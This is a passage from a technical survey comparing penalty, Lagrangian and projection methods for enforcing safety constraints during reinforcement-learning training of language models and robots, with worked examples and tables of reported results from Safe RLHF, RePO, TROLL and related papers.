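Projecting both before and after Adam avoids this. The first projection gives (−0.5, 0.5), Adam rescales it to (−0.5, 0.05), and the second projection gives (−0.275, 0.275), which improves the task. Ignoring momentum, projecting twice can never reverse progress on the task, because the final update's inner product with the task gradient is a sum of squares weighted by Adam's positive scales.

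Helcig and Alistarh also project first, to keep the unwanted component from building up in momentum. After Adam's step, they adjust the compression choices until the total size meets the budget exactly, then project the momentum again for the new position. In their tests on a standard allocation problem, this met the budget to within 10⁻⁸, while Lagrangian methods missed it by about 0.1. The correction is accurate because a formula gives the expected size. A trainer has to estimate a rate of harm from samples, so a similar correction for safety would be only as accurate as that estimate.

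### Projecting in Adam's own metric

A trainer can instead combine the scaling and the projection in one step:

x = D(g − νn), where ν = (n·Dg) / (n·Dn)

This is the step closest to Adam's that leaves the protected behaviour unchanged, if changes to weights with small scales count more towards the distance. It has the same form as CPO's update, with Adam's scales in place of the inverse of H. For the gradient (2, 0) it gives (0.18, −0.18), and for (1, 2) it gives (−0.09, 0.09). Both steps are orthogonal to (1, 1) and improve performance on the task.

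*Adapt or Forget* (Sahu, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of metric in a theoretical analysis of Adam under changing objectives. Its projection returns the weights to an allowed set and measures distance by the inverse of Adam's scales. The paper does not study a safety constraint.

Another option is to give each weight vector a single adaptive rate, as in *Riemannian approach to batch normalization* (2017), so that Adam does not distort the gradient's direction within a vector. A projected update could still move along a protected direction that spans several vectors, since their rates can differ.

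Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-DRIFT*, replace the hard projection with a limit on drift, and control it by choosing the training data. They measure drift by its effect on the model's outputs for a set of reference prompts, using the Fisher matrix F, which approximates KL for small changes. The best step within their limits is then proportional to

(F + αI)⁻¹ g

This shrinks the gradient's components along sensitive directions instead of removing them. If F is 9 along (1, 1) and 0 along (1, −1), and α = 1, the gradient (2, 0) becomes (1.1, −0.9), which has a tenth of the original component along (1, 1). The method then searches for training examples whose combined update, including the optimizer's scaling, comes closest to this step. It chooses them once, using gradients at the starting weights, so it can't correct leaks that arise later.

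### Projecting the weights

Correcting the weights themselves can undo accumulated drift, whichever part of the optimizer caused it. Tian, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Trainable Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning*, let an ordinary optimizer such as AdamW take its step, then pull each layer's weights back to within a set distance of the pre-trained ones. In their tests on image models, this made the fine-tuned models more robust to unfamiliar images.

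The method learns the permitted distances from the training loss, so they can grow when a larger change helps the task. A safety limit would need a fixed distance. Even then, a small change in weights can change behaviour a lot if it lies in a sensitive direction. If the protected direction is known, the trainer could instead subtract the total movement along it since the start of training.

### What exact projection leaves unprotected

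Even a step exactly orthogonal to the directions that matter for safety protects behaviour only to first order. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that training can start orthogonal to these directions and still curve into them.

For example, let x be movement in a task direction and y movement in a protected direction, both starting at 0, and let the task reward be x + γxy. The gradient is (1 + γy, γx), which starts at (1, 0) and so does not initially change y. As x grows, the second entry grows too. After a short time t, x is about t and y is about γt²/2. If the damage to safety is hy²/2, it is about hγ²t⁴/8, so doubling this short training time multiplies the damage by about 16. Springer and colleagues prove the same fourth-power growth as a lower bound for early training under their conditions.

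They conclude that projection methods deal only with the initial state of the problem. This is too strong for a trainer that projects every gradient, because the theorem describes training without that repeated correction. In the example, projection would remove γx at each step and y would stay at 0. Their argument is stronger when the trainer computes the protected directions only once, as Chen and colleagues did, because the sensitive directions can change with the weights. Recomputing the protected directions, as Sun and colleagues do, helps, but the trainer then needs to project the old momentum again.

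### Projecting the output distribution

TROLL, the method that Becker, Freymuth and colleagues (2025), in *TROLL*, introduced to replace ratio clipping, projects the model's token probabilities instead of its gradients. For each token in a response, it compares the current policy π with the sampling policy μ. If KL(π ‖ μ) exceeds a limit ε, it replaces π in the training objective with the closest distribution that meets the limit:

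projected π ∝ μ^(η/(η+1)) · π^(1/(η+1))

This is a weighted geometric average of the two policies. A one-dimensional search finds the weight η for each token.

Suppose μ gives "Sure", "Sorry" and "Well" probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and training has moved them to 0.89, 0.01 and 0.10. The KL is 0.48. With a KL limit of 0.05, TROLL projects the probabilities to about 0.63, 0.25 and 0.12. Unlike ratio clipping, TROLL responds to the drop in the probability of "Sorry" no matter which token was sampled.

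TROLL calculates gradients through the projection, so tokens outside the limit still contribute to learning. Unlike PPO, it also has a penalty that pulls the model's actual output back towards the projected one.

Projecting a whole vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens would take too much memory. TROLL therefore keeps at most 64 tokens per position, and usually needs only 5 to 10 to cover 99.999 per cent of the probability. The overhead depends on the vocabulary, not the model's size, so it matters less for larger models. Becker and colleagues estimate that omitting the other tokens adds an error of about a hundredth of the KL limit.

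The table shows success rates on held-out maths problems for two models and several training algorithms.

| Algorithm | Qwen3-8B, clipping | Qwen3-8B, TROLL | Qwen2.5-7B, clipping | Qwen2.5-7B, TROLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 64.0% | 69.1% | 32.3% | 38.9% |
| Dr. GRPO | 65.3% | 67.4% | 33.1% | 38.9% |
| PPO | 60.2% | 71.5% | 32.4% | 35.3% |
| GSPO | 0% | 70.6% | 9.3% | 39.0% |

GSPO, a variant that computes ratios for whole responses, diverged with clipping but stayed stable with TROLL. On programming tasks, TROLL improved success rates by 7 to 18 percentage points. It restricted about as many tokens as clipping did, so restricting more tokens does not explain the gains. The experiments did not measure refusals or harm.

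TROLL's limit applies to the distribution inside the training objective. The model's actual output can still exceed the limit, because gradient clipping and Adam act after the projection and the penalty only pulls the output back toward the limit. TROLL does not project at inference, so users receive this unprojected output. The next training round also samples from it, so any excess carries into the new starting point. Like ratio clipping, TROLL has no effect if the trainer takes only one optimizer step per batch.

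The method also does not limit total drift, because it measures distance from μ rather than from the original reference policy π₀. In principle, a developer could project towards π₀ instead and keep applying the projection during use. Each token's distribution would then stay within the limit however Adam's updates had changed the weights, but every response would require running both models.

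## Which formulation holds up best in reported experiments?

No formulation consistently performs best. A fixed penalty beats a Lagrangian method in one paper on robot control and loses to it in another, and projection methods have hardly any reported results on language models. Most comparisons change the normalization, clipping or tuning along with the formulation.

### Control tasks

In the earliest of these comparisons, the four-legged robot experiment described above, Achiam and colleagues found that CPO stayed close to its limits while a learned multiplier adjusted too late. Ratio clipping and Adam don't affect CPO's result, because CPO calculates each policy step directly, but the other method's result depends on how its multiplier was tuned.

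Zhang and colleagues compared their hinge penalty, P3O, with three other methods on two simulated tasks. In AntCircle, a four-legged robot earns reward for running in a wide circle but must stay inside a narrower safe region. The limit on episode cost is 50. In PointGather, an agent collects apples and avoids bombs, and the limit is 0.5. The table gives means over five seeds with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

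| Method | AntCircle reward | AntCircle cost (limit 50) | PointGather reward | PointGather cost (limit 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3O (penalty) | 253.9 ± 11.7 | 46.2 ± 7.5 | 4.57 ± 0.54 | 0.51 ± 0.10 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 189.8 ± 52.1 | 27.7 ± 7.3 | 3.49 ± 0.33 | 0.48 ± 0.09 |
| FOCOPS | 232.1 ± 19.9 | 34.5 ± 11.2 | 3.14 ± 0.79 | 0.51 ± 0.14 |
| CPO | 214.5 ± 26.3 | 57.7 ± 9.4 | 3.11 ± 0.29 | 0.73 ± 0.17 |

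P3O earned the most reward on both tasks, and CPO's average cost was above the limit on both. PPO-Lagrangian, by contrast, used only 55 per cent of its allowed cost on AntCircle, which probably explains part of its lower reward. Zhang and colleagues found PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS sensitive to the multiplier's starting value and learning rate, so different tuning might have narrowed the gap.

P3O also handled two limits at once in a navigation task, including one that the untrained policy violated. But the comparison with its rivals doesn't isolate the effect of the hinge, because P3O also clips the ratio in its reward and cost terms, while CPO uses a KL limit and a line search. P3O was stable over a wide range of weights, but it also normalizes its advantages, and Zhang and colleagues do not report the same runs without normalization.

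P3O did much worse in experiments by Ding and colleagues. They tested PPO-EAL, which adds a quadratic penalty to a Lagrangian, on four simulated tasks. Within each task, every method used the same network design. PPO-EAL clips the ratio in both terms and normalizes both advantages, and the baseline was a version of P3O with normalized costs. Each cost is 1 when the robot exceeds a physical threshold and 0 otherwise, so the limits apply to violation rates. The table shows results for a walking four-legged robot over the last 100 training steps.

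| Method | Joint position (limit 1%) | Joint velocity (limit 0.1%) | Joint torque (limit 0.005%) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 8.3% | 0.40% | 0.014% | 27.19 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.78% | 0.076% | 0.0043% | 27.07 |
| P3O | 0.17% | 0.11% | 0.0013% | 25.65 |
| PPO-AL, an earlier augmented Lagrangian | 0.71% | 0.13% | 0.011% | 26.93 |
| PPO-EAL | 0.72% | 0.094% | 0.0042% | 27.54 |
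| PPO-EAL with momentum | 0.84% | 0.081% | 0.0036% | 27.59 |

This time P3O had the lowest reward and slightly exceeded the velocity limit, while PPO-Lagrangian met all three limits with a reward within 2 per cent of the best. The "momentum" in the last row is a term that adjusts the multiplier in response to changes in cost, like the derivative term in a PID controller.

The differences between the Lagrangian methods are too small to rank them. The PPO-EAL figures come from a single random seed, 42. Ding and colleagues ran PPO-EAL with four more seeds, and its torque violation rate ranged from 0.0042 to 0.013 per cent. Seed 42 was the only one of the five that clearly met every limit. When momentum was added, two of the five did. Ding and colleagues report no repeats with other seeds for the rival methods.

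Tuning also seems to matter. When Ding and colleagues tried six combinations of limits with all other settings fixed, plain PPO-EAL passed only on the one from the main comparison, while the version with momentum clearly passed on three.

The robot-arm task gives another reason for caution. PPO without any constraint reached a reward of 18.5 and PPO-Lagrangian 18.7, while P3O reached 33.3 and PPO-EAL 35.4. A constraint can only rule out policies, so it can't raise the best achievable reward, and the gap must reflect how well each run trained.

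In one test, Ding and colleagues raised the coefficient of the quadratic penalty. By their criteria, the policy met its limits at up to 20 times the default but not at 50 or 100 times. They suggest that a large penalty amplifies noise and the bias from clipping. The pattern is not clear-cut, though, because at 10 times the default the torque rate averaged 0.0068 per cent, also above the limit. That run passed because its final value was 0.0048 per cent. Differences of this size also appeared between seeds, so the test can't show that clipping was responsible.

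On a real robot that assembles gears, PPO-EAL succeeded in 80 per cent of 20 trials and unconstrained PPO in 30 per cent. The average peak force in successful trials was 53.4 newtons with unconstrained PPO, 28.7 with PPO-EAL, and 21.5 with PPO-EAL plus momentum. This is good evidence that the constraint helped, but the experiment didn't compare PPO-EAL with another constrained method. Even the lowest average was above the 15-newton limit used in training.

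### Safe RLHF

Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues published in 2023, brought the Lagrangian method to language models. Annotators judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately. They marked each response as harmful or harmless across 14 categories and ranked pairs of responses. The cost model C learned from both kinds of label. For a pair in which y₁ is more harmful than y₂, its loss is

−log σ( C(y₁) − C(y₂) ) − log σ( s₁C(y₁) ) − log σ( s₂C(y₂) )

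Here σ is the logistic function, and s is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one. The first term trains the ranking. The other two push the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless ones below it, which gives the limit on average cost a fixed reference point.

The multiplier follows an unusual rule:

ln λ ← ln λ + α · λ · (average cost − limit)

The average cost is a moving average of the cost model's scores. Because the step in ln λ is proportional to λ, the multiplier grows slowly when it is small. With α = 0.04 and an average cost 2 above the limit, λ takes about 114 updates to rise from 0.1 to 1, but only 13 more to pass 10. A model that has behaved well for a long time could therefore misbehave for many updates before the penalty becomes large.

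Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, and changed several settings between rounds.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on average cost | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Starting multiplier | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Multiplier learning rate α | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Weight on a supervised loss | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Cost model's accuracy on harm labels | 95.6% | 84.5% | 85.9% |

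The supervised loss trains the model on example answers to preserve its general abilities. Every round used ratio clipping at 0.1 and a KL coefficient of 0.1. The published settings list neither gradient clipping nor advantage normalization.

Harmful responses on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08 per cent for Alpaca-7B to 2.45 per cent after the third round. In pairwise comparisons by human judges, the final model's Elo rating was 364 points higher than Alpaca-7B's for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness.

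These results show that the whole procedure worked, but not how much the multiplier contributed. Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the model to find new dangerous prompts and added them to the training data. Each round also used new preference labels and newly trained reward and cost models.

In a separate first-round experiment that comes closer to testing the multiplier, Dai and colleagues replaced it with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the two better, but GPT-4, acting as judge, still rated the results below Safe RLHF's.

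That result counts against a plain weighted sum, which has no cost limit below which the penalty switches off. It is not evidence for or against a hinge penalty such as P3O's. The two methods may also have differed in their clipping, since fixed weights merge reward and cost into one signal, while Safe RLHF's equations clip them separately.

### When safe answers offset unsafe ones

The most direct objection to Safe RLHF, raised earlier, is that a limit on average cost lets very safe answers offset unsafe ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*.

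RePO penalizes the average of max(0, C), so a very safe answer cannot offset an unsafe one. In each batch, safe responses contribute only a reward term, while unsafe ones contribute both reward and cost. The weight λ rises with the average excess, up to a cap, and never falls. RePO therefore behaves more like a growing penalty than a Lagrangian method.

The table compares RePO with Safe RLHF. The middle columns use the same cost model that guided RePO's training, and the last column uses GPT-4 on a different set of prompts.

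| Starting model and method | Average cost | Safe, by the cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before training | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, before training | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

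The Safe RLHF result on Llama illustrates the objection. Its average cost was almost 7 below the limit of zero, yet the cost model rated 23 per cent of its answers unsafe. RePO improved safety without reducing helpfulness, as the average reward rose slightly on both models.

Peng and colleagues describe the comparison as an ablation of the rectified penalty, but the penalty was not the only difference between the methods. On Alpaca-7B, they used a downloaded Safe RLHF model that Dai's team had trained with its own settings. On Llama, RePO's learning rate was 2.5 times as high as Safe RLHF's. RePO also multiplied its reward term by 0.05 and its cost term by 1. Since λ started at 1, cost initially had 20 times the weight of reward on unsafe responses. The Safe RLHF settings list no such scaling.

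The training curves, averaged over five seeds, support the objection more directly. On prompts where Alpaca-7B already met the average limit, Safe RLHF barely reduced the number of unsafe responses. About a third of each batch was still unsafe at the end of training, compared with a few responses under RePO.

This is strong evidence against limiting the average of an unbounded score. It is weaker evidence against multipliers, because a Lagrangian method can avoid the same problem by using 0-or-1 costs, as Constrained GRPO does.

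RePO's update has its own weakness because its penalty uses the cost advantage, which is a response's cost minus the cost the critic predicted. If the critic predicts a cost of 8 and an unsafe response has a cost of 5, the advantage is −3, and the penalty makes that unsafe response more likely. The cost term does nothing to make the safer responses that should replace it more likely.

### A fixed penalty instead of a multiplier

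Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, remove the multiplier and use the same kind of hinge penalty as P3O, with its weight w fixed at 20. They also replace Safe RLHF's cost model with a classifier that estimates the probability that each response is harmful.

Pandit and colleagues argue that the guarantees for Lagrangian methods cover only an average over training, and that nobody can usefully average a large model's weights over a whole run. The swings in the earlier small problem support this argument. But a fixed penalty doesn't necessarily protect every answer, and Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their method also limits only the expected cost.

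The paper's guarantee is weak at the settings it used. Under the theorem, the best policy exceeds the limit by at most ε if the weight w is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest possible reward. The trainer clips reward scores at 50. If rewards can get that high, a weight of 20 allows an excess of 2.5, but the cost can never be more than 1. The proof also assumes that the best safe policy has a non-negative average reward. Without that assumption, the required weight doubles.

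The experiment is more useful because it varies the cost model and the objective separately. It uses JailbreakBench, a set of 200 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. Human evaluators and WildGuard, an independent safety classifier, judged the responses.

| Cost model | Objective | Safe, by humans | Safe and helpful, by humans | Safe, by WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Lagrangian | 57.0% | 47.0% | 53.0% |
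| Safe RLHF | Fixed hinge | 67.5% | 62.5% | 63.5% |
| New classifier | Lagrangian | 71.0% | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| New classifier | Fixed hinge | 91.5% | 85.5% | 93.5% |

The hinge raised the share of safe answers by 10.5 percentage points with Safe RLHF's cost model and by 20.5 points with the new classifier. The test used only 200 prompts, so the margin of error on the smaller gain is about 9 points, before counting variation between training runs. The larger gain is well outside that margin. A similar test on the authors' own prompts gave gains of 6.3 and 18.3 points.

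Of the language-model studies here, this one comes closest to isolating the formulation, but the two objectives also balance the other parts of the loss differently. Safe RLHF divides its reward and cost terms by 1 + λ but leaves the supervised loss undivided, so the weight on cost cannot exceed 1. The fixed penalty gives cost a weight of 20, and the settings for those runs give the supervised loss a weight of 16. If the Lagrangian runs used the same supervised weight, that loss restrained the policy much more than it did in the fixed-penalty runs. Adam doesn't correct this, because it rescales the total gradient, not each term separately.

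The KL penalty differs too. Safe RLHF puts half of it in the reward and half in the cost, which gives

(R − λC) / (1 + λ) − (β/2) · KL

Multiplying through by 1 + λ gives a KL coefficient of β(1 + λ)/2 relative to reward. At λ = 20 this is 10.5β, compared with β under the fixed-penalty method. At the same weight on cost, the fixed penalty therefore leaves the policy much freer to drift from the reference, which could explain some of its advantage.

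The new classifier could also have slowed the multiplier's growth, because its scores run only from 0 to 1 and the excess over the limit is therefore small. Under Safe RLHF's update rule with α = 0.04, an average excess of 0.1 would take about 240 updates to raise λ from 1 to 20. A fair test would retune the multiplier's learning rate for the new scale.

The hinge may never have switched off. The published settings give the threshold d as −0.4 or −0.5, but costs can't be negative. If these values are literal, the average cost is always above the limit, and the method becomes a plain weighted sum. If the minus sign instead follows Safe RLHF's convention, the limit is 0.4 or 0.5. The penalty would then stop while nearly half the responses could still be harmful, so the limit would not explain a result of 91.5 per cent.

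Pandit and colleagues also compared a multiplier that varied between 3 and 10 with a weight fixed at 30. Many jailbreak responses stayed unsafe with the varying multiplier. With the fixed weight, every response was safe, but many became less helpful. The two settings differ both in the size of the weight and in whether it adapts. Testing a fixed weight of 10, or a multiplier allowed to reach 30, would separate the effects of these two differences.

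One criticism of Safe RLHF's cost model rests partly on a miscount. The argument is that the number of ranked pairs grows faster than the number of harm labels, so the ranking term can push a harmless response's score above zero. In the example given, a very safe response scores −0.9, and five responses are enough to give a slightly less safe one a score of +0.1. But the loss used by Dai and colleagues includes a label term for both responses in every pair, so the number of label terms grows just as fast. With equal counts, the second response's best score is −0.45, which is still on the safe side of zero.

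The classifier may be better for other reasons. When Pandit and colleagues trained it on Safe RLHF's data, it correctly labelled 970 of 1,000 test responses. They report that the original cost model labelled only 578 correctly, because it rated most harmless answers as unsafe. Dai and colleagues measured an accuracy of about 85 per cent or more, which is hard to reconcile with this result.

All three language-model methods have the same clipping error in their published equations. They use a minimum in the cost term, which, as described earlier, removes the penalty from a high-cost token once it has become much more likely. The detailed training loss in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* also has the wrong sign on cost, so implementing it as written would reward harm. The gradient formula in the main text has the right sign, and the results suggest that the code does too.

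### Which experiments vary one thing at a time?

The best recent evidence for a learned multiplier is Constrained GRPO's driving test, where learned multipliers enforced the limit much better than fixed weights with the same order of normalization. The test again compares a multiplier with a weighted sum, not with a hinge. A-GRPO's large lead over PPO-Lagrangian doesn't isolate the effect of the formulation either.

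Only a few studies change a single heuristic while a constraint or a small penalty is active. Girgis and colleagues varied the order of normalization and weighting. Wang removed the division by the standard deviation, using a small bonus instead of a harm penalty. Shah and colleagues varied the estimator and placement of the KL penalty. Chen and colleagues measured how much Adam restores of what projection removes from an update. Tian, Jin, Park and their colleagues varied the limits of ratio clipping, but on reasoning tasks without a harm constraint.

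In the table, "derived" means that algebra or a worked example predicts the effect, and "measured" means that an experiment varied the heuristic or recorded its effect directly.

| Family | Ratio clipping | Gradient clipping | Normalization | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Derived: can remove or reverse the push against harm. Untested on a safety task. | Derived: a rare penalty can lose to reward at any weight. Untested. | Measured: the order of operations changes how much a fixed weight matters. | Derived: a rare penalty may need about 3.5 times the weight. Untested. |
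| Lagrangian | Derived: raising the multiplier can't restore a gradient that clipping has removed. Untested on a safety task. | Derived: the multiplier can grow without effect. Untested. | Measured: combining first over-enforced limits in one task and under-enforced them in another. | Derived: the multiplier can compensate, but momentum adds delay and overshoot. Untested. |
| Projection | Untested: CPO and PCPO don't use it. | Derived: clipping the total length keeps the projected direction but can leave a correction too short. Untested. | Derived: rescaling the cost gradient alone gives a step of the wrong size. Untested. | Measured: 3.6 to 4.7 per cent of the step's length leaks back. Effect on behaviour untested. |
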